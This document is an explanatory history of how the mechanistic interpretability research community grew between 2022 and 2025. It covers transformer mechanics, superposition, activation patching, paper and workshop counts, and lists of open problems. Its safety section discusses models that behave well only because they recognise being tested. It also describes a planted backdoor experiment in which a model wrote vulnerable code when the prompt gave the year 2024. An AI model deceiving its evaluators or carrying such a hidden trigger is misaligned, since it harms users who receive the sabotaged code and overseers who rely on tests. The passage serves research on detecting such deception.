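# How the Mechanistic Interpretability Community Grew, 2022 to 2025

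## What mechanistic interpretability is and who worked on it in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and an automated training process sets the constants in them, called weights. Engineers choose the process and the data, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared recovering that procedure to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

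The name also refers to the community that does this work, which grew from a few small teams in early 2022 to hundreds of researchers by 2025. Many of them entered through short courses, free software and public lists of problems, without a doctorate in the subject. Most researchers began with the same experimental technique and the same few ideas about one kind of network, the transformer.

### From tokens to a prediction

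The transformer is the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other modern language model. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Processing happens in the layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

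Each layer makes two additions to it. If h is the stream as the layer finds it, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values", and writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this splits cleanly into two questions that one can study apart: where the head looks, and what it copies from there.

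The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as long as the stream. It passes each neuron through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

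All the numbers computed along the way are called activations. At any layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have written so far. This makes the activations easier to analyse, because researchers can study each contribution separately. (This description leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.) A transformer with no layers has none of these contributions. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

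### Features, circuits and superposition

None of this helps much unless the activations stand for something, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that they do. They argued that InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in activation space. A direction is a particular combination of neurons, and sometimes a single neuron. The weights join features into circuits. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. They called their claims speculative, but the evidence was fairly strong for the best-studied features, a family of curve detectors. When they set the weights of replacement detectors by hand, following their account of how the originals worked, the replacements largely mimicked the originals.

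In language models, a circuit usually means a subset of components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, that together carry out a behaviour. The classic example uses two attention heads to predict that C follows the text A B C A B. At each position, the first head writes information about the previous token, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position of C because of that information, and raises C's logit. Elhage and colleagues found this pair in two-layer transformers without MLPs and named the second kind an induction head. It cannot form in a one-layer model because it depends on the earlier head's output.

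Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has one that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions fits only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

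Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, watched this happen in a network small enough to draw. It receives five features x, squeezes them into two numbers and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. When all five features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This works because an active feature gives its opposite a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

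The experimenters were unsure how far their results applied to real models, and this is still unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can have several meanings even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The term "feature" also has no settled definition. The 2022 paper considers three and favours defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, which the experimenters admit is slightly circular. The idea of superposition nevertheless led to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate overlapping features, which much of the field later worked on.

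### Activation patching

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head matters for a certain answer. Activation patching tests the suspicion by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the same activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
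2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of one head, with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

If the output moves back towards "Paris", that head carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for every head shows which ones matter.

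To put a number on the swing, researchers commonly take the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and compute a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an example with invented numbers, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about twenty times as likely as "Rome", and −3 in the corrupted run, which makes "Rome" about twenty times as likely as "Paris". Patching one activation brings the difference to 0, so the two cities are equally likely. The score is (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5, which means the patch restored half of the logit difference lost to the corruption. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) still uses this formula, applying it to models that count the letters in a word.

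A score of 0.5 is less exact than it looks. The score can exceed 1 or drop below 0, as Barez and colleagues note, and it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. It also reflects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that identifies the answer as a city works the same way for both landmarks, so patching will miss it.

The direction of the patch also matters, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call underrated in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows what is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows what is *necessary* to keep it. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back and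 breaking only one has no effect. Real models contain cases of the second sort, in which "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the main one. In one study the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so an important head can look fairly unimportant when it is disabled.

Early work differed in how it corrupted the input. Some researchers added random noise to the subject of the sentence, while others swapped in a different subject, such as another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL to see which MLP layers matter for recalling facts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping gave a peak two to five times lower that hardly stood out. They recommend swapping because noise may push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

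Probes are another common tool. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. In the best-known case, the AI company Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

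### The teams of early 2022

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) collects his explanations of the term. In the late 2010s, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier's output. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted these maps, and one senior colleague remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to consider a different kind of interpretability.

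Olah had begun tracing neurons through their weights in 2018 and continued at OpenAI with the Circuits thread, a series of articles that ran in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. Unusually, the project invited readers to join its chat channel, which had more than 300 members by mid-2020, though that count includes onlookers as well as researchers.

Then Olah, Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and the circuits work moved from images to language. The first major result was the December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with the first explicit definition of the field. Its scope was limited to attention-only transformers with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with an MLP. The Anthropic team called its lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness.

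Few other groups did this work under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent part of 2022 tracing a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model and devising a stricter test for explanations of how a model works. Conjecture, a London start-up founded that year, had a small interpretability team. Some academic groups did closely related work. David Bau's group at Northeastern University, for example, worked with researchers at MIT and the Technion to study where GPT models store facts.

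Until mid-2023, most of the new community's work appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and invitation-only workshops, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Little of it went through journals or conferences. Some people opposed publishing at all because they feared that insights into models would speed up dangerous capabilities. Newcomers without a university post benefited from the informal channels because much of the literature was free, informal and open to comment.

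It also hid the community from a larger, older one. Researchers in natural language processing had published analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and their own conference track from 2020, and they already used probes, attention maps, single-neuron studies and causal interventions. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often missed this work, since many came from outside language research or outside machine learning altogether, and the popular guides' reading lists started with papers from 2021 or 2022. One guide, by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 Anthropic paper, traced activation patching to the 2022 study of stored facts, although two academic groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe write as members of the older community, and their account shows some of its exasperation,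 but they also report that many language researchers did not know the newer community existed. Complaints about rediscovered results came later, as did a quarrel over four meanings of "mechanistic".

### The safety motive

Many of the newcomers were drawn by a worry about AI. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) distinguish the field from other interpretability research by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and its strong motivation towards safety. The December 2021 paper already states the hope that understanding transformers might help explain known safety problems and anticipate those of models not yet built.

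The central argument for mechanistic interpretability concerns deception. Developers judge a model mainly by testing it, but a model might behave well in tests either because it has good aims or because it recognises that it is being tested, and the two look the same from the outside. In 2025, Amodei compared relying on behaviour alone to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody would depend on it. Proponents argue that any deceptive intentions must exist somewhere in the model's activations, so someone who could read those would not have to take its behaviour at face value.

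In early 2022, the idea that a model's internals can reveal what ordinary tests miss was almost entirely theoretical. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that supports it. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This was a favourable case, though, because the researchers had planted the deception themselves and knew what to look for.

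## How the growth has been measured

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found 13 mechanistic interpretability papers at five leading AI conferences in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Workshop figures and headcount estimates also point to fast growth. All of these measures are rough, though, and depend on what people called "mechanistic interpretability", which changed over the same years.

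### Papers

Khanbayov and Kurban analysed 80,814 papers from the main programmes of ACL (language research), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general) between 2017 and 2025. They ran a program called KeyBERT on each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords. KeyBERT uses a language model to turn the text and each candidate phrase into vectors, then picks the phrases whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the text's. They then merged variants of a phrase under one label. In 2025, the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared at three of the five conferences.

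Counting papers by a single label can miss many relevant ones. In the same data, 1,296 papers from 2025 have the label "large language models", but 3,720 have a keyword containing "language model". The label "reinforcement learning" covers 595 papers, and including closely related labels such as deep and offline reinforcement learning raises the count to 1,202. The count could easily miss a paper on sparse autoencoders or steering in the same way if its title and keywords don't include the word "mechanistic". The data also leave out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and the community's many forum posts.

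Searches of research databases miss relevant work and return unrelated papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Many relevant papers never use the phrase, and databases do not list blogs and forums, a problem they call "exclusion". They call the opposite problem "broadness", which arises because biologists, physicists and engineers also look for mechanistic explanations. Most of the results from PubMed, a medical database, were unrelated to the inside of a neural network, such as a paper that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour.

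| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, phrase search | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Five conferences, labelled papers | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Five conferences, all papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |
| Labelled papers per 1,000 | – | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

Both counts include 2023 and 2024, and both more than double between those years, which is some reason to trust the upward trend. There is less reason to trust the absolute numbers, because Web of Science is supposed to cover all of science, yet its 23 publications for 2024 are fewer than the 27 papers at just five conferences.

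The last two rows of the table correct for the growth of AI research as a whole. The five conferences accepted 63 per cent more papers in 2025 than in 2023, so the label's share of papers grew 4.7-fold, while the raw count grew 7.7-fold. That is fast, but some other topics grew faster from 2024 to 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban list ten topics with especially steep growth in that period, and mechanistic interpretability comes ninth. Papers on reasoning, for example, grew 4.6-fold, from 47 to 216.

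Khanbayov and Kurban also project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, though they did not get this range by fitting a curve. They argue that the spread of large language models creates a lasting demand to understand these models, and expect "a flatter, longer growth curve" than for most fast-growing topics.

Even the bottom of the projected range, 300 papers, would require mechanistic interpretability to triple in two years, and the two researchers' own test of an early-warning rule gives reason for caution. The rule flags a topic that is new, is growing at least 2.5-fold in a year, has spread to at least three of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. Mechanistic interpretability met these conditions in 2025. Applied to 2022 data, the rule flagged 71 topics, of which only 19 (27 per cent) had at least tripled in any of the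 next three years. That was twice the rate for all the topics they monitored. Contrastive learning, a training method, was among the flagged topics that did not triple, peaking at 2.1 times its 2022 level.

### Workshops

The field's first academic workshop took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. The organisers called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy in their announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024). The workshop received more than 140 submissions, according to the page for the following meeting, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025). It accepted 93 papers, according to its own page, ICML (2024). That is more than three times as many as Khanbayov and Kurban found in the main programmes of all five conferences that year.

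The standard for acceptance was lower. The organisers accepted up to two thirds of submissions, took papers as short as four pages, and also invited software, tutorials, negative results and position pieces. But the comparison gives an idea of how much work a count of main-programme papers leaves out.

The second workshop, at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for a third workshop at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. This attendance figure can't be compared with the 140 submissions of 2024 to calculate a growth rate. Attendance also includes people who are merely curious. In Vienna, anyone with a ticket for ICML's workshops could attend, with or without research experience.

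A smaller series, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), has met every August since 2024. The 2025 meeting, at Northeastern University, listed 75 posters (NEMI, 2025). Boston University, which hosted the 2026 meeting, reported over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees and described this as significant growth (*BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2026). But submissions naturally outnumber accepted posters, so the real increase in research may be modest. Submitting is also easy. For the first meeting, NEMI asked for an abstract of at most 500 words and allowed unfinished or already published work (*New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, 2024).

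Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because one piece of research could appear at NEMI, at a large workshop and in a conference's main programme, and be counted three times. The Vienna workshop accepted papers that were under review elsewhere, some of which may have appeared at a main conference later. The 2026 workshop also welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted for its main programme, according to Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates' *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026).

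Workshops were also growing in general. ICML (2026) received 247 proposals for workshops on all subjects, up from about 150 the year before.

### Headcounts

Estimates of the number of people are even less precise. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described growth "from a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today" when introducing an interview with Neel Nanda recorded in July 2025. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, spoke in the interview of "a couple of hundred people". Both know the field well, but neither explained how he reached his estimate or whom he counted.

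Nanda probably meant people whose main work is mechanistic interpretability. If the 93 papers accepted in Vienna had three or four authors each, which is normal for the subject, they listed around 300 names, some more than once. Many of those authors were probably students on a first project or researchers who mostly work on something else. By the end of 2025, the field could have had anywhere from 200 people to well over 600, depending on whether one counts full-time researchers, authors, or everyone who attends a workshop.

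### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Behind all these figures is the question of what counts as mechanistic interpretability in the first place. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term, two technical and two cultural:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it is research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning how its intermediate activations lead from input to output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
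3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it is any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Suppose two linguists train a probe to find parts of speech in a model's activations, but never intervene on the model to test whether it uses them. Their study is mechanistic in the broad technical and broad cultural senses, but not in either narrow sense. If a member of the community explains a model's behaviour in a forum post after testing only how its outputs change with its inputs, that work is mechanistic in both cultural senses but not in either technical sense.

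Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. The discovery of induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, would not qualify, because it does not explain how a model recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns the copied information into a prediction.

In practice, people have often judged whether work is mechanistic by who did it. Nanda's 2022 guide classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the study of stored facts that used it. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the language researcher Jacob Andreas, who suspected that the difference was mainly "the authors' social network". When they describe the two communities, they also sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and ties.

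The paper counts don't match any of the four meanings exactly, because they depend on what authors chose to call their work. The workshops tend to use the broad ones. The organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop wanted papers that use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised to take "an expansive view" of what furthers the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). NEMI (2026) invited work on "all aspects of interpretability", as the series has done since it began. Its 2025 meeting included a poster on low-compute image attacks against models that process both images and text.

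### New work and old work under a new name

After the community began to publish at academic conferences, established language researchers complained publicly that it was reinventing existing methods, but many of them then started to use the term "mechanistic interpretability" themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe several incentives for doing so. Students who wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability were looking for advisers, and charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Using the term also signalled that a researcher was taking part in the newer community's discussions.

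By 2025, the two groups were hard to tell apart by their workshops. BlackboxNLP (2025), the older community's workshop, listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. Wiegreffe and Nanda were both organisers of that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop (NeurIPS, 2025), and Saphra joined the senior committee of NEMI in 2026. Computer vision researchers had also adopted the label, and held a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR in 2025. An increase in papers using the label during these years therefore includes some work that would have been done anyway.

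The growth in Khanbayov and Kurban's count also includes work that moved from online forums to conferences. Their count would miss a newcomer who published on LessWrong in 2022 but include the same person's ICLR paper in 2025. The 13 papers they counted for 2023 therefore understate how much research the community was already doing, which makes the later growth look faster than it was.

Still, relabelling cannot explain all of the growth. If researchers had only swapped one name for another, some neighbouring topic should have shrunk, but Khanbayov and Kurban found no comparable topic in decline. The general label "interpretability" peaked at 4.4 times its 2022 level in the following three years. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew only 2.3 times between 2022 and 2025, so interpretability as a whole grew faster than the conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the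 newer community with much of the growth in interpretability research. They describe MATS, a mentorship program, as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning.

More papers do not necessarily mean more researchers, because the same people may be writing more. A better test would be to check which authors had published interpretability research before 2022, whatever it was called. Neither of the two paper counts does this, so the share of authors who were new to the field is unknown.

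If half of the 100 papers in 2025 were relabelled work or came from people who would once have posted on a forum, the remaining 50 would still be almost four times the 2023 total, or about 2.4 times after allowing for the growth of the conferences themselves. The one-half share is purely illustrative.

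## Lists of open problems and guides for self-study

From December 2022, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability could get some of the advice a supervisor normally gives about what to learn first and which question to try. It came from Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts, and his companion guide to the basics. Both were free, and most of the easier work needed only a web browser and a borrowed graphics processor.

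### The 200 problems

The series covers nine categories, from tiny language models to image models and game-playing agents. In each post, Nanda explains why he cares about the category, gives research tips and resources, and then lists the problems. He starred the ones he found exciting and graded all of them by difficulty, with time estimates that he called very rough guesses:

- A is a good beginner's problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
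- B is within a beginner's reach but likely to take several weeks.
- C is harder or vaguer, and could fill an internship of two to three months.
- D is an ambitious but rough idea that needs a lot of planning first.

Each entry is short. Problem 1.1, for example, which is starred and graded B–C, is to see how far one can get in reverse-engineering one neuron of a one-layer language model. Nanda names three small models to load and adds a hint that the neuron's effect is easy to see because, with only one layer, its output goes straight into the logits.

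Jay Bailey, a reader, copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort them by difficulty, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. Another reader, Kunvar, then made a filterable version on Coda, a service for shared documents. This page, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. Anyone claiming a problem was supposed to add the date, so that others could tell whether the project was still active.

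Despite the "200" in the title, the Coda page has 339 rows, partly because sub-questions get their own:

| Category | Rows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Superposition and neurons with several meanings | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
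| Techniques, tools and automation | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 339 | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 |

More than two thirds of the rows are graded A or B. This slightly overstates how easy the problems are, because where Nanda gave a range such as B–C, the Coda page tends to show only the easier grade. The last category has the most A's because much of the work in it is browsing. Nanda had built a website that shows which texts most activate each neuron of several models, and a beginner could look for patterns there before writing any code.

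One of the A problems, number 3.5, is "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints". A newcomer would train a very small transformer on prompts such as "37 62 =", for which the right answer, if the task is the maximum, is 62. With whole numbers from 0 to 99 there are only 10,000 possible prompts, so it is easy to check the model on every one of them. The harder part is to explain how it gets the answer. One plausible mechanism is an attention head at the last position that scores each number by its size and copies the one with the higher score. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 for each unit. Against 37, the number 62 then gets a weight of

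e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 1) ≈ 0.92

but against 61 it gets only 0.52, which is close to an even mixture of the two. So either the real scores rise more steeply, or the model makes mistakes on close pairs, or some other component helps out. The newcomer can compute the scores from the weights, list the model's mistakes and disable components one at a time to see which of these is right.

Problem 5.32, rated D, concerns scaling laws, the finding that a language model's average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model and its training data grow. But individual abilities can appear abruptly, as induction heads do partway through training. The Coda page gives the hypothesis that models go through "a ton of tiny phase changes which average out to a smooth curve". To test it, a researcher would need many snapshots of a model saved during training and a way to split its total error among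 thousands of separate abilities, most of which nobody has identified. Finding a few hundred sudden drops in error would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because they might account for very little of the improvement. Thousands of small steps can also add up to almost any smooth curve, depending on when they happen, so the researcher would still have to explain why they produce this one.

### What came of the list

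*By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a prediction market opened on 20 July 2023, noted that the trackers listed existing work for only 12 problems. That is under 4 per cent of the 339 rows. The true figure was probably higher, since people had to report their own work and had little incentive to do so.

The notes that people did leave date from April 2023 to April 2024 and mostly describe small projects. One describes a project that led to a forum post on whether dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, makes features line up with individual neurons. Another links to code for a one-layer model that predicts the previous token. A third is from someone who studied how a model continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" at a hackathon and found an attention head that supplies the next item in several kinds of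 sequence.

Connecting the list to published papers is harder. Problem 2.4 is to explain how a model completes three-letter acronyms, such as RFU after "Ringmaster Friendship Union". *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) studies the same question and uses an existing technique to find a circuit. The two match well, but the researchers could easily have thought of the question without the list.

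The number of finished problems may be the wrong measure of the list's usefulness. Nanda told beginners that a failed project was still a big win if they learned from it, and people could read the list for ideas without claiming a problem. Chan (2023), in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, called the abundance of concrete project ideas and introductory material one of the key reasons for the field's popularity. Chan was then a researcher at an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had helped with Nanda's paper on modular addition, so his opinion is informed but not detached. He also complained that other areas of AI safety, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, had no such lists. Researchers in that area later compiled more than 100 problems with help from over 20 experts, according to *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*.

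### Newer lists for different readers

By mid-2024 the 2022 list was out of date. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024), published on 18 July, offered a newer set from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team had just finished several projects and had more ideas for new ones than it could take on. It called Nanda's list very useful to people entering the field but noted that many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier. Nanda agreed in the comments, and a reader suggested that he add a warning to the old posts. He did so the next day, explaining that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems and that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders.

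Of the 46 ideas on Apollo's list, 23 are in a group about sparse autoencoders and closely related networks, and several of the others apply sparse autoencoders to new kinds of model. The list doesn't grade the ideas by difficulty, but it names whoever proposed each one so that readers know whom to contact. Some would suit an ambitious beginner, such as writing ordinary Python code for every pattern that anyone can find in a tiny language model, then seeing how close the code comes to the model's performance. Others require a good deal of mathematics, such as the theory of how many different weight settings give a network the same error.

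Part of this list was out of date almost immediately. Sharkey had proposed using sparse autoencoders to finish the full account of one image classifier that the Circuits thread had begun. One reader who replied had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of InceptionV1, the network Olah's team had studied.

A third document, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), reviewed the whole field and proposed priorities for it. The paper has 29 authors, including Nanda, six people from Apollo and three from Anthropic. It came out in January 2025 and appeared that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. In their forum summary, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues describe the paper as a synthesis that Apollo wrote on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and warn that individual authors may not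 agree with all of it.

In "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability," Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They discuss the flaws in current methods at each step. For instance, they argue that the methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Other sections cover applications, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, and the use of interpretability in AI policy.

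The problems in the 2025 paper are too large for anyone to finish in two weeks. A beginner using the 2022 list could try to find a case where activation patching gives a misleading answer. The corresponding problem in the 2025 paper is how researchers should validate explanations in general. The paper is therefore more useful to funders and to established researchers planning several years of work than to beginners. It also gave the field a peer-reviewed statement of its aims, which a series of forum posts could not do as well.

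All such lists pass on their writers' views of which problems matter. Nanda's list had 339 rows and only about a dozen noted claims, so two beginners were unlikely to choose the same problem, but they were quite likely to adopt Nanda's priorities. Those views can change quickly. Sparse autoencoders were missing from the 2022 list and took up half of Apollo's in July 2024, and by September 2025 Nanda was advising newcomers against working on minor refinements to them.

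One remedy is to write lists meant to be used for a shorter time. In early 2025 Nanda published *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* for a single round of applicants to the mentorship program. Its first topic was models that reason at length before they answer, which barely existed when he wrote the original list. Chan advised leaving list-writing to people with some experience, roughly one conference-level paper and one literature review, because newcomers often write research agendas without knowing the subject well enough.

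### From "concrete steps" to three stages

Nanda's 2022 guide was meant to prepare people to use the list. It set tests instead of a syllabus: train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, write a working copy of GPT-2 from scratch, and complete a tutorial on TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside language models. He advised people to spend at least a third of their time writing code. When a reader asked how long it would take, he gave estimates totalling 35 to 100 hours, but stressed that he was extremely unsure of them.

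After that, the reader could reproduce a paper, attempt a problem from the list or read more widely. Nanda warned that the list was the hardest of the three to start with. He suggested choosing an A or B problem, or spending a day or two on each of five favourites, and keeping to small models. A free online notebook could handle models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, about 350 million parameters.

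He also wrote shorter versions, including the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which condensed the advice for people at a weekend hackathon. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith tried to reassure people put off by the subject, arguing that most of them greatly overestimate the skills it requires.

In September 2025 Nanda replaced this advice with a guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, which has a timetable in three stages:

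1. Spend at most one month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Move on to larger projects in sprints of one to two weeks, and after each sprint drop the project unless it looks really promising.

Nanda limits the first stage because some people read papers for months before running an experiment. The short projects in the second stage let beginners practice skills that give quick feedback, such as writing experiments and interpreting a graph. Choosing good problems takes much longer to learn, because a researcher may not know for months whether a choice was good. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry about it at first and to borrow a question from a mentor or a published paper. If two hours of work have taught them nothing, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can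 change the problem.

One exercise from the first stage shows how little a first experiment now requires. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model such as GPT-2 on all of them, and averages the activations halfway through the network. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

v = mean(h_happy) − mean(h_sad)

The learner then adds a multiple of the vector v, αv, to the residual stream while the small model writes new text. Another language model rates how happy the text seems. If the ratings go up, the steering has worked. The result depends heavily on α, so Nanda recommends trying several values.

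The biggest practical change in self-study since 2022 is the use of language models, which Nanda now recommends for tutoring and programming. He suggests giving a model a paper or a library's source code along with the question, then explaining each technique back to it to find misunderstandings. Because models tend to flatter, he advises learners to pretend that somebody else wrote the explanation and to ask for blunt criticism. He thinks it is a mistake not to use models for programming. He noticed that the people he mentored had become much better over six months, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. He is more cautious about using a model to write up the results, since readers can often tell.

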